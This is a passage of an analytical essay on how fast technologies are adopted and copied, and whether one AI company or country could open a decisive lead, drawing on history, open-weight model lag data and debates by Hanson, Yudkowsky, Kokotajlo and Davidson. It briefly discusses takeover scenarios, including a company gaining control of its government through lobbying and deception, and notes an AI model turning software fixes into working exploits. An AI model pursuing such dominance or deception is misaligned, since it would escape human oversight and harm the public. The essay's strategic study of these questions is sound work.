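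The researchers then ran a second experiment with the 31 firms that were still in business and had the die. They reminded all the owners of its benefits. In 15 firms they also explained the conflict over pay, and offered one cutter $150 and one printer $120, about a month's earnings, for showing the owner that they could use the die. Thirteen firms in each group had not yet adopted it. Within six months, five of the 13 that received the offer had adopted the die, and none of the 13 that received only the reminder had.

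The experiment covered few firms, so the result could be luck, but if the offer had made no difference, the chance of all five adopters falling in that group would have been only about 2 per cent. The experiment can't fully separate the effect of the money from the effect of the explanation that came with it. The median firm could save $413 a month with the die, so it would have recovered the cost of the two bonuses in about three weeks. The owners either had not thought of changing how they paid people or found it too much trouble.

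The usual reasons for slow adoption did not apply to the die. It was free, it worked, it needed no new building, and the firms competed in export markets. The owners of the Indian weaving mills lacked information mainly because nobody had told them about better practices, but in Sialkot some of the people who knew the most about the die had a reason to mislead the firm's owner.

### Anaesthesia and antisepsis

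A similar difference between who benefits and who bears the burden helps to explain two histories in surgery. In October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a patient at a Boston hospital while a surgeon removed a tumour from the patient's neck. Anaesthesia may have been possible long before then, but once it had been invented, surgeons adopted it quickly. Those in London and Paris were using ether before the end of the year, and it soon spread through most of Europe.

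Antisepsis, the killing of germs in and around wounds, took a generation to come into general use. Joseph Lister, a surgeon in Glasgow, began treating wounds with carbolic acid in 1865 and published his results two years later. Deaths among his amputation patients fell from 16 of 35 before he used the method to 6 of 40 afterwards. But many surgeons ignored him or tried the acid half-heartedly, and some still operated in coats stiff with old blood in the 1880s. Hand-washing was even slower to catch on. The American doctor Oliver Wendell Holmes urged it in 1843 to protect women from childbed fever, and Balas and Boren note that it took decades to become universal.

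The surgeon Atul Gawande compared anaesthesia and antisepsis in a 2013 essay, *Slow Ideas*. Anaesthesia dealt with pain, which everyone in the room could see and hear, and it made the surgeon's work easier because the patient lay still. Antisepsis dealt with invisible germs that many doctors did not believe in. It gave the surgeon extra work, the carbolic acid burned his hands, and the benefit went to the patient days later. A surgeon could see ether work on his first patient, but to see that carbolic acid worked he had to compare death rates over dozens of operations, and few surgeons kept such figures.

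More intelligence would have helped with the evidence for Lister's antiseptic surgery, since a good statistician could have made the case much sooner. It would have done less to prevent the sore hands that surgeons got from carbolic acid.

### A cure that the navy lost

Adoption can also go backwards. Scurvy, which comes from a lack of vitamin C, killed huge numbers of sailors on long voyages. In 1747 James Lind, a Scottish naval surgeon, divided 12 sailors with scurvy into six pairs and gave each pair a different treatment. The two men who ate oranges and lemons recovered fastest. The Royal Navy began issuing lemon juice throughout the fleet only in 1795, and scurvy then almost disappeared from its ships.

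Nobody knew why lemon juice prevented scurvy. Many doctors credited its acid, which implied that limes should work at least as well as lemons. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with limes from British colonies in the West Indies. Lime juice is only about a quarter as effective, and contact with air and copper pipes during processing weakened it further. For some years hardly anyone noticed, because steamships had made most voyages too short for scurvy to develop.

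The effect of the change showed in the Arctic, where a British naval expedition of 1875–76 carried lime juice and still suffered badly from scurvy. Some doctors began to doubt that juice had ever been the cure, rather than suspecting the limes, and a new theory blamed poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's first Antarctic expedition, which set out in 1901, carefully inspected its tinned food, but its men still developed scurvy. In 1907 two Norwegian researchers produced the disease in guinea pigs by restricting their diet, which made it possible to test foods properly. Chemists identified vitamin C in the early 1930s.

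A country can have a working method for 60 years and lose it without anyone deciding to give it up. Methods that people use without understanding are the most likely to be lost this way, because nobody can tell which changes are harmless. The Indian mills lost practices in a more ordinary way, when their managers left. Such losses add to unrealised advances, and an actor with a better theory or better records would be better able to keep the methods it had adopted.

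### AI as a "normal technology"

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so the word does not mean unimportant. They distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products and adopting them. Organisations, laws and habits then have to change before the full benefit arrives. The speed of each stage is limited, so they expect the economic and social effects to take decades even if the methods improve quickly.

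Their position has since moved closer to that of people who expect rapid progress. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative, expect its abilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still think human and organisational change will set the pace. They criticise both people who believe superintelligence will remove every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed. When someone points out that clinical trials will delay AI-designed drugs, for example, they want to ask how trials could become faster.

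The evidence of 2026 fits their view so far. More than a billion people use AI, but the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that output per hour in American businesses outside farming had risen by 2.1 per cent in a year, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. One reason may be that many people use AI only a little. In an earlier interview, Narayanan put it at something like an hour per working week. If 40 per cent of workers spend one hour in 40 with AI, and get half as much again done in that hour, total output rises by only

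0.4 × 0.5 ÷ 40 = 0.5 per cent.

But productivity figures can't settle the matter. They do not separate AI from everything else that affects output, and electricity also had little visible effect on them for decades before the surge of the 1920s. Weak growth in 2026 suggests that the large effects have not arrived yet, but it is weak evidence of how large they will be.

### Could AI do the adopting?

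The main reply is that AI, unlike earlier technologies, could do much of the work of adoption itself. People had to redesign factories around electric motors, but an AI system might itself rewrite a company's software, learn its procedures from its records and pass on what it learned to every other copy the same day. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner expected that companies could take on AI systems much like new remote employees, with little need to reorganise first.

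Such systems would remove some of the delays described above but not others. They aren't paid by the piece, so they would have less reason than Sialkot's cutters to hide the benefits of a new tool. They could compare results from thousands of operations, which would have helped Lister. They could do less about buildings that still have 20 years of life in them, or about a farmer who wants to see one harvest before trusting the seed. Business owners must also adopt the AI systems themselves, by giving them the authority to change how the business works, and they may do this slowly.

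The reply to Kapoor and colleagues requires only that one organisation, most likely an AI company, can adopt new methods much faster than the society around it. It does not require superintelligence to be all-powerful, which they describe their opponents as assuming. *Lab vs. Life* contrasts the normal-technology view with *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence emerges in relative isolation inside a laboratory. On the normal-technology view, AI improves through constant trial in the outside world, so slow adoption also slows development. In the scenario, the laboratory uses its own AI and does not have to wait for outside users.

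Experience inside the laboratories partly supports each side. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so adoption there has been far faster than in the economy as a whole. But when Kapoor and colleagues had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. AI has probably done better at coding because code is much quicker to check than a choice of research question.

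### The effect on a lead

Slow adoption strengthens premise 1. Potter's list contains about 1.1 major inventions a year, and most new technologies in Grübler's American data took 15 to 30 years to spread. Multiplying that rate by a 20-year lag, as with the waits before invention, gives another 22 or so major inventions that at any time exist but are not yet in common use. Using the 45-year average for all countries gives about 50. Both figures are rough illustrations, and they include cases like hybrid corn in western Kansas, where keeping the old method made sense.

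These advances are mostly public, however, so a leader gains on its rivals only by adopting them sooner. The same applies to its own inventions, since inventing a method first brings no lasting advantage if a rival finishes adopting it sooner. Suppose a leader develops a new way of making steel three years before its rival, but needs 15 years to replace its old plants. If the rival needs only ten years from when it develops the method, because it is building new plants anyway, it will be using the method throughout its industry 13 years after the leader invented it, two years before the leader does.

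A leader that could adopt a new method in one year instead of 15 could have the new plants running before its rival had begun. To do that across a whole country, it would need the power to close old factories, retrain or replace workers and overrule objectors, which few governments have in peacetime. An AI company that adopted every improvement overnight would do research far faster than anyone else, but it would still depend on power stations, chip factories and customers that change at the ordinary pace.

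## How quickly rivals copy a leader

Premise 3 requires a leader to keep its results from rivals long enough to use them. The time available depends on the copying lag, which is the time between a leader's achievement and a rival's equivalent one. Past lags range from a few weeks to several decades, largely because a rival may have to learn up to three things: that something is possible, how it works, and how to make it reliably.

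News that something is possible usually spreads fastest, often on the day the leader first uses it. Rivals then no longer have to worry that their effort is doomed. They can even infer that something is possible from the leader's silence. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin.

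The design of a device takes longer to leak, and the skill of making it takes even longer to spread, because people learn much of that skill by practice and never write it down. In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser, which a Canadian laboratory had described in print. No laboratory succeeded using written instructions alone, and those that built a working laser had been in contact with somebody who had already built one.

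### Mansfield's survey

Companies' secrets leak quickly. The economist Edwin Mansfield collected data from 100 American firms for *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985). On average, rivals learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They knew in detail how it worked within about a year of the firm having a working version. If development takes three years, rivals typically hear of the project by the halfway point.

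Knowing how a product works is still some way from selling a copy. In an earlier study of 48 new products, Mansfield and two colleagues found that imitation took about 70 per cent as long as the original development and cost about 65 per cent as much. Suppose a product takes three years to develop, and a rival learns the design a year after it is finished. The rival's version then appears after

1 + 0.7 × 3 = 3.1 years.

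In 2001, Rajshree Agarwal and Michael Gort found that, for 46 products introduced between 1887 and 1986, the average time before a competitor entered the market fell from almost 33 years at the start of the period to 3.4 years at the end.

Engineers pass on much of the knowledge that leaks between firms. In *The Sources of Innovation*, von Hippel (1988) describes specialists at competing American steel mills who helped one another with technical problems. Much of the information they needed was unpublished, and the people most likely to have it worked for rivals. An engineer who refused to help could expect no help later. Scientific findings spread faster than techniques, perhaps because techniques are harder to write down. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* uses citations to estimate the usual lag between firms at 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology.

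Mansfield's figures are averages for firms that mostly sold their products, so rivals could buy one and take it apart. A state that keeps a weapon in a bunker, or a laboratory that uses an AI system only internally, gives rivals less to study.

### Bostrom's technology races

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* includes a table of when ten countries first obtained six strategically important technologies. He concludes that the leader's advantage over its nearest competitor typically lasted between a few months and a few years. These are his dates for the two superpowers:

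| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Difference in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 4 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 1 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 1 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | Less than 1 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 1 |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | 1970 | 1975 | 5 |

Several entries depend on what counts as the same achievement. The Soviet device of August 1953 used some fusion but got most of its energy from fission. The Soviet Union did not test a two-stage hydrogen bomb like the American one until November 1955, which makes the lag three years instead of nine months. However, the American device of 1952 weighed dozens of tons, and no aircraft could have carried it.

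In spaceflight, Alan Shepard followed Yuri Gagarin by only three weeks, but his flight lasted 15 minutes and did not go into orbit. John Glenn orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin. Bostrom's dates for missiles appear to refer to deployment. The Soviet Union carried out the first successful full-range test in August 1957, 15 months before the United States, so which country led depends on whether the measure is testing or deployment.

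The table also leaves out races that one side gave up or never entered. The United States landed people on the Moon in 1969, and no other country has done so. It had a stealth aircraft in service in 1983, and no other country had one until China did in 2017. Because the table lists only technologies that both superpowers wanted badly enough to obtain, it makes copying look faster than it usually is. Countries with fewer resources took much longer. China launched its first astronaut in 2003, 42 years after Gagarin.

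### The Soviet atomic bomb

The Soviet atomic bomb shows that a stolen design may save a rival little time. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945, six weeks before the Americans tested it. The bomb used explosives to squeeze a ball of plutonium until a chain reaction started. Fuchs supplied its dimensions, its materials and the design of the part that triggered the reaction. Theodore Hall, a younger physicist at Los Alamos, independently passed on information about the same method, so Soviet officials could compare the two accounts.

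Espionage had already helped Soviet scientists choose a route to the bomb. In 1943 Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, learned from intelligence reports that a reactor could turn uranium into plutonium. This offered a way to avoid separating two nearly identical forms of uranium, which was difficult. After Hiroshima the American government published a history of its own project, the Smyth Report, which described the main methods in general terms. The Soviet government had it translated and printed 30,000 copies.

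Kurchatov's team still needed the plutonium. The Soviet Union had little uranium at first. Its specialists found about 100 tons in defeated Germany, which saved perhaps a year. Factories had to learn to make graphite far purer than industry had ever needed. The first Soviet experimental reactor started on 25 December 1946, four years after the first American one. A full-size production reactor followed in June 1948, but its aluminium tubes corroded, and workers received large doses of radiation while replacing them. A separate chemical plant then had to extract the plutonium from highly radioactive fuel.

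Physicists also had to repeat many measurements. Lavrentiy Beria, the secret police chief who ran the project, feared that the intelligence might be a trap and used it largely to check the scientists' work. Most of the scientists did not know it existed.

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. The bomb was a close copy of the American design, which the project's leaders preferred to a lighter Soviet one because they knew that it worked. The full-scale Soviet effort began in August 1945 and took four years, while the American project took less than three from September 1942, when General Leslie Groves took charge. The historian David Holloway estimates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years, so without it the lag would have been five or six years.

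American officials had expected a longer nuclear monopoly. Groves spoke of up to 20 years, and as late as July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. A leader may therefore have much less time than it plans for.

### Britain's export bans

Britain tried for more than a century to stop its industrial methods from leaving the country. From 1718 Parliament punished people who recruited skilled workers for foreign employers, and workers who ignored an order to come home could lose their property. Later laws banned the export of textile machinery, including cotton-spinning machines.

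Richard Arkwright opened his first water-powered spinning mill in Derbyshire in 1771. A German merchant, Johann Gottfried Brügelmann, had a similar mill running near Düsseldorf by 1784. American investors took longer. Moses Brown, a Rhode Island merchant, bought spinning machines built on Arkwright's principle, but nobody could make them work properly. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had been apprenticed to one of Arkwright's partners, sailed to New York without telling the authorities his trade. He judged Brown's machines useless, built new ones largely from memory, and had them spinning cotton by the end of 1790.

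The ban on skilled workers leaving mattered more than the ban on exporting machines, but it was almost impossible to enforce because officials could search crates but had no way to check what a passenger knew. Parliament let skilled workers leave freely from 1824 and ended the restrictions on machinery in 1843. The laws may have slowed the spread of some machines, but we can't tell by how much from the lags of 13 and 19 years, since America's shortage of mechanics and plentiful supply of cheap British cloth could also have delayed adoption.

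### Why advanced weapons are harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that copying weapons has become harder since the early twentieth century. A fighter aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each part can interfere with others, so engineers discover many problems only by building and testing the whole machine. The experience of solving those problems stays with the teams that did the work, and hackers who steal drawings do not get it.

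Gilli and Gilli compare how long rivals took to match two advanced weapons. In December 1906 Britain's navy commissioned HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship that made its predecessors obsolete. Germany had its first equivalent in service less than three years later, because its shipyards and steelworks could already do most of what the new design required. The American F-22 stealth fighter entered service in 2005. China's J-20 followed about 12 years later, despite extensive Chinese espionage, and early J-20s used Russian engines because Chinese industry still struggled to make good enough engines.

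The case of Fogbank supports their point about experience. Fogbank is the code name of a secret material used in nuclear warheads. The United States last made it in 1989 and needed more in the 2000s. It had kept records of the process but few of the people who had worked on it. The new version failed until engineers found that the original process had relied on an impurity nobody had known was important. So even a country that invented something and kept its own documents may need years to make it again.

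In replies published in the same journal, Michael Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh questioned how widely the argument applies. A stealth fighter is among the hardest things to copy, and many weapons are far simpler. Iran's Shahed drone appeared over Ukraine in 2022, and within about three years the United States had its own cheap drone modelled on it. Horowitz had argued in 2018 that military AI would spread faster if commercial companies developed the underlying technology, because many buyers could then obtain it.

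A rival may not need an equal copy either. By outside estimates, China had built about 300 J-20s by 2025, more than all the F-22s the United States ever built. Even if each J-20 is somewhat worse than an F-22, the larger fleet could still match the smaller one, especially near China's bases. The comparison by Gilli and Gilli is therefore stronger evidence of a long lag in equivalent technology than of a long lag in military power.

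### Present lags in AI

Copying an AI model can take only months. Many companies publish open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, so their performance shows which abilities are available to everyone. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares an open-weight model with the first publicly available proprietary model that scored as high on an index of general ability.

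On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, matched the level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The lag is longer in cybersecurity. In October, *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* (Lee and Barry, 2026) compared models on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) places that between two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). The best closed models had by then reached 171. Some of the scores are based on only a few tests.

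Harder tests tend to give longer lags. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an earlier model, GLM-5.2. On short tasks, the model matched closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take an expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model released nearly seven months earlier. Even so, both lags were shorter than most of those AISI measured in 2025, which ran from six to ten months.

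Open models have trailed the best closed models in general ability by an average of four months since January, according to *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026). *How far behind are open models* reports a gap of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to tests they have seen.

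All these figures measure how long ago the leaders were where the follower is now. The lead that matters for the argument is the time the follower will take to reach the leaders' present position. The two times are equal only if both sides keep moving at the same pace.

### What the public figures miss

Comparisons of public releases measure a rival's lag from the day the leader released its model, although the leader had the model earlier. Ergo's 177-day lag is counted from Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5 in June, but selected organisations had been using Mythos Preview, a model of the same class, since April. If Mythos Preview would have scored about as high, Ergo's true lag was about eight months instead of six. Anthropic's staff presumably had the model even earlier. Open-weight developers also have unreleased models, but Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro only 11 days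 after announcing it, so counting unreleased models would probably shift the leaders' dates more.

The leading companies can also be ahead as a group without any one of them being ahead of the others. In October Mantell and Stewart reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place on Epoch AI's general index with 169 points, while Google's best model had 166. All three companies were months ahead of any model the public could download, but unless one of them was hiding something much better, none had a measurable lead over its nearest rival.

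### How AI knowledge spreads

Companies publish some of their advances themselves. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it in its first GPT model the following year. Even an announcement can be enough for rivals to copy an advance, because it shows them that the approach works. In September 2024 OpenAI showed that a model trained to reason at length before answering did much better on hard problems, but it hid most of the reasoning and gave few details of the training. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, DeepSeek-R1, 130 days later by Raschka's count, and published a working method that other rivals could use.

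Rivals can also learn from a leader's model by training their own models on its answers, a technique called distillation. American companies accuse Chinese ones of relying on it and have tried to block it. 佘 (2026) points out in the Chinese commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* that Moonshot improved its model after those defences had become stricter. Moonshot attributes its progress to its own designs. Neither point establishes how much distillation contributes, because the defences may not block all of it and a model with an original design can still be trained on another model's answers.

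Researchers who change employers take their experience with them, much as Slater did. Knowledge also spreads through theft. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing the company's confidential files on AI chips and data centres while he was secretly working with Chinese firms.

Stealing a finished model would be more useful than stealing the drawings of a bomb or an aircraft, because the parameters are a file and a thief with suitable computers could run an exact copy the same day. But the thief would not learn from the file how to train the next model, and would still need the computers. Since 2022, 72 per cent of the world's new AI computing capacity has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. A rival with the same model but a seventh of the computers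 could run far fewer copies of it.

Even defensive work can give knowledge away. When programmers publish a fix to open-source software, anyone can study the change to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that GLM-5.3 turned published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update. It did this for six versions, at about $1,000 each.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on leakage

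In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky debated on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether one AI project could outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson argued that progress consists mostly of small innovations made by many parties, and that most of these soon leak. In his view, a project that tried to do everything itself would have to outpace all the others combined, while its rivals bought, borrowed and copied one another's improvements.

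Hanson also compared earlier jumps in the pace of growth. Early humans owed their success partly to their genes, which other apes could not copy. Farming spread slowly as other peoples copied it, and industrial methods spread faster. Britain, where the industrial revolution began, became richer and more powerful than its neighbours but did not leave them hopelessly behind. He expected the next jump to be at least as widely shared.

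Yudkowsky replied that a rival can copy an improvement only if its own system can use it, and that AI systems with different designs might have little to exchange. More importantly, he thought that a few deep insights could let an AI improve its own ability to make improvements. If it then did years of research in days or weeks, it would not need to trade for other people's innovations, and a leak would come too late to matter. Hanson answered that insights big enough to put one team so far ahead have been very rare.

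Developments since then favour Hanson's view on leakage. The leading companies use broadly similar methods and repeatedly overtake one another. Distillation also works between models with different designs, which weakens Yudkowsky's point about compatibility. Yudkowsky was closer to right about concentration, since a handful of companies now build general systems and nobody assembles an AI from thousands of specialised parts bought on a market.

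His main scenario remains untested, because no AI has yet improved itself much faster than rivals could copy it. If one did, even today's lag of three months could leave a rival years behind in technology.

### Lags compared

The cases below start and end at different events, so differences of a few months mean little. The larger differences depend mostly on what the follower had to build. American rivals in Mansfield's survey needed only information, and AI developers need mainly software and access to chips. The Soviet Union had to create an industry, and China had to master the engines and materials of a stealth aircraft.

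| Leader's achievement | Follower's equivalent | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|
| Gagarin's orbital flight, 1961 | First American in orbit, 1962 | 10 months |
| New product or process at an American firm | Rivals know in detail how it works (Mansfield) | 1 year |
| Soviet full-range missile test, 1957 | American full-range test, 1958 | 15 months |
| HMS *Dreadnought*, 1906 | First German equivalent in service, 1909 | 3 years |
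| American two-stage hydrogen bomb, 1952 | Soviet two-stage bomb, 1955 | 3 years |
| American atomic bomb, 1945 | Soviet atomic bomb, 1949 | 4 years |
| F-22 in service, 2005 | J-20 in service, 2017, probably less capable | 12 years |
| Arkwright's spinning mill, 1771 | Slater's mill in Rhode Island, 1790 | 19 years |
| General ability of the best public AI models | Best open-weight model, December 2026 (Raschka) | 3 months |
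| Cybersecurity ability of the best closed AI models | Best open-weight model, October 2026 (Lee and Barry) | 6 to 7 months |

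## When a lead grows instead of shrinking

By the time a rival has copied an achievement, the leader has moved on and may be further ahead than before. Whether the lead grows depends mainly on how much of the leader's progress comes from its own earlier gains and how much from knowledge its rivals share.

### How a lead starts

An actor can pull ahead in one big step, or by improving slightly faster than everyone else for many years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) looks at how often technologies advance in big steps. For each trend, such as the length of bridges or the speed of crossing the Atlantic, the researchers calculated how many years of progress at the previous rate each new record represented. Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 units a year. If the next record, set five years later, is 800 units, it represents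 100 years of progress, so it arrives 95 years early. The researchers called a jump large if it was worth at least 100 years, and robust if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

Of the 38 trends, 20 contained a jump of at least ten years' progress, and 12 contained one that was both large and robust. Ten events caused all the large, robust jumps. One was the atomic bomb, which caused a jump of about 7,000 years' progress. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half to about twice the power of TNT, weight for weight. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

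These figures are an upper bound on how common such jumps are, because AI Impacts chose trends because they looked likely to contain them. The two AI trends in the study, computer chess and image recognition, had no jumps of ten years or more.

Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, traces some of the jumps to thresholds. Aeroplanes improved for 16 years without affecting the record for crossing the Atlantic, because none could fly the 1,600 miles or so without stopping. The first to make the flight, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best liners. Crossing times alone gave no warning of this jump, but a rival that tracked how far aeroplanes could fly might have seen it coming.

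A jump does not always produce a useful lead. The steamship *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. Germany's Paris Gun, in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles high when the previous record was about one mile, but it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Rivals caught up quickly after some of the most important jumps. The American lead in atomic bombs lasted four years, and the Soviet lead in long-range missiles lasted about 15 months. So a leader that starts with a jump still needs some way to stay ahead.

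### The scale problem

A small project needs more than a lead over its nearest rival to gain a decisive advantage, because the rest of the world is so much larger. Katja Grace's reading-group notes include Paul Christiano's estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need a 10,000-fold rise in productivity. As a rough check, world output is about $100 trillion a year, so a project that spends $1 billion is one hundred-thousandth of the world economy. A 10,000-fold rise in productivity would make it equivalent to a $10 trillion economy, a tenth of the total. Matching the whole world would take a 100,000-fold rise, or nearly 17 doublings. By comparison, the atomic bomb improved on earlier explosives by a factor of about 2,000, and only in power per kilogram.

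A larger leader needs less growth to match the rest of the world. A company that spent $100 billion a year would have to increase its spending 1,000-fold, or double it about ten times, to match world output. A country with a quarter of world output would only have to triple its output to match everyone else.

Christiano thinks a small group would normally sell or lease its technology, since a technology is worth more when more people use it. Grace gives the example of writing. A lone inventor of writing would probably have been wrong to keep it secret, even though it might have looked like an invention that could make one person all-powerful. On this view, a small project that hoards its discoveries falls behind the larger groups that share theirs.

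### Kokotajlo's hoarding model

In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a project could pull ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. He assumes that AI progress resembles the Industrial Revolution but runs 10 to 100 times faster. In his model, each project chooses whether to publish its innovations or keep them secret, and it can use both its own secrets and everything that has been published. The project with the most secrets can therefore do more than any other single project, even if the others together invent far more.

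Some invented numbers show how much of an advantage this gives. Suppose a leader makes 10 secret innovations a year and a rival makes 8, while both can use another 100 that others publish. After five years the leader has gained 550 innovations and the rival 540. The rival gains 108 a year, so the time it needs to reach the leader's present position is

10 ÷ 108 ≈ 0.09 years,

or about one month. If nobody published anything, the leader would have 50 innovations and the rival 40. The gap would still be 10, but the rival would need 10 ÷ 8 = 1.25 years to close it. The same secret research is worth a month or 15 months, depending on how much everyone else makes public.

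Kokotajlo later decided he had overlooked something like this. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused a lead counted in ideas with a lead measured in time. He compares two projects that keep everything secret to identical cars speeding up on a slip road. The distance between them grows, but a car that entered three seconds ahead is still three seconds ahead on the motorway. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas are public, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance then grows only a little, and the lead in seconds shrinks dramatically.

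In the example with the public pool, a leader that was three years ahead would hold 324 more innovations than its rival. If everyone's research then became ten times faster, the rival would gain 1,080 innovations a year, and the same 324 would be a lead of less than four months. To be three years ahead again, the leader would need to be 3,240 innovations ahead, which would take almost 150 years because the gap would now grow by 20 a year.

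The argument fails even if, as Kokotajlo had argued, the lead needed for dominance gets shorter as progress speeds up, from about 30 years in the industrial era to 3 years if everything happens ten times faster. In the example, 30 years at the old pace and 3 years at the new pace both produce 3,240 innovations, and the leader has a tenth of that number before and after the speed-up.

### Do leaks speed up too?

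Kokotajlo also claimed that leaks and spying would not speed up 10 to 100 times along with research, because people would still work in companies and governments much like today's and use much the same internet. If so, this would help the leader, though less than one might expect.

Suppose each secret leaks after a year on average. The leader then holds 10 secrets at any time and the rival 8, a difference of 2. Both gain 118 innovations a year, counting those that leak, so the leader is about six days ahead. Suppose research then becomes ten times faster but secrets still last a year. The leader holds 100 secrets and the rival 80, both gain 1,180 innovations a year, and the lead is still about six days, but each day contains ten times as much progress. If leaks had also sped up tenfold, the lead would have fallen to about 15 hours. Slow leaks can therefore keep a lead from shrinking when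 research speeds up, but they do not lengthen it.

Some ways of copying depend on human speed. Engineers take months to change jobs, and a spy may need years to reach a useful position. Other ways probably don't, such as training a model on a rival's answers or using AI agents to break into its computers. Kokotajlo was not very confident about leaks, since he thought AI might make spying easier or harder.

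A project that hoards its discoveries also needs money. Kokotajlo pointed out that investors and parent companies often support AI companies for years without a profit, and that DeepMind was then losing about a billion dollars a year. Such support is harder to rely on when the economy is growing fast. If the economy doubled every year, a backer whose wealth stayed the same would have an eighth of its former share of the economy after three years, while rival projects that sold their technology could reinvest the proceeds.

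Kokotajlo still thinks a single company could get far enough ahead if research were concentrated enough. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he suggests that 30 per cent of the important research would probably be sufficient at the start of a speed-up lasting several years. Suppose 100 innovations are made each year, and the leader makes 30 and keeps them secret, while its rival depends on the 70 that others publish. After five years the leader is 150 innovations ahead, which is just over two years of progress for the rival. This substantial lead requires that nothing leak for five years. Kokotajlo also thinks a company might gain control of its own government through lobbying and deception, which would let it avoid the scale problem.

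### When larger economies grow faster

Tom Davidson considers a different way for a lead to grow in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Today a country can't quickly turn extra output into extra workers. If AI and robots could do every job, it could, because it would simply build more of them. The additional workers would raise output further, so a larger economy would grow faster than a small one. Davidson describes this with the equation

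*Y* = *Y*₀ / (1 − *kY*₀*t*),

where *Y*₀ is a country's output at the start, *t* is the time in years and *k* sets the strength of the effect. It means that the growth rate at any moment is *k* times the country's output. With *k* = 0.1, a leader that starts with an output of 1 and a follower that starts with 0.5 develop like this:

| Year | Leader's output | Follower's output | Ratio | Ratio if both grew at the same fixed rate |
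|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 0.67 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 5 | 0.83 | 6 | 2 |
| 9 | 10 | 0.91 | 11 | 2 |

With ordinary exponential growth, the leader would stay twice as large for ever.

The follower, however, is on the same path as the leader, ten years behind. It reaches an output of 1 in year 10 and 10 in year 19. The lead measured in time never changes, as with Kokotajlo's two cars, but the amount of output that ten years represent grows.

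In year 10 the leader's output would be infinite, so the equation has to fail before then. If the leader reaches a physical limit and stops growing, the follower could catch up a decade later. Davidson notes that the leader might use that time to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled most of the rest could make its lead permanent. He leaves open whether a country with, say, 60 per cent of world output could take more than 60 per cent of the solar system.

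The equation also assumes that growth will accelerate. Davidson says most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth significantly, even if it can do everything people can. One country could dominate in this way only if output eventually doubled at least every couple of years, which depends on how quickly robots can build factories, power stations and more robots.

### Trade, self-sufficiency, copying and precedent

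Davidson then examines four objections. One is that if countries trade, the relevant size is that of the whole trading bloc. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so if the other countries traded with one another, they would form an economy three times as large and outgrow it. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can pull away from everyone else.

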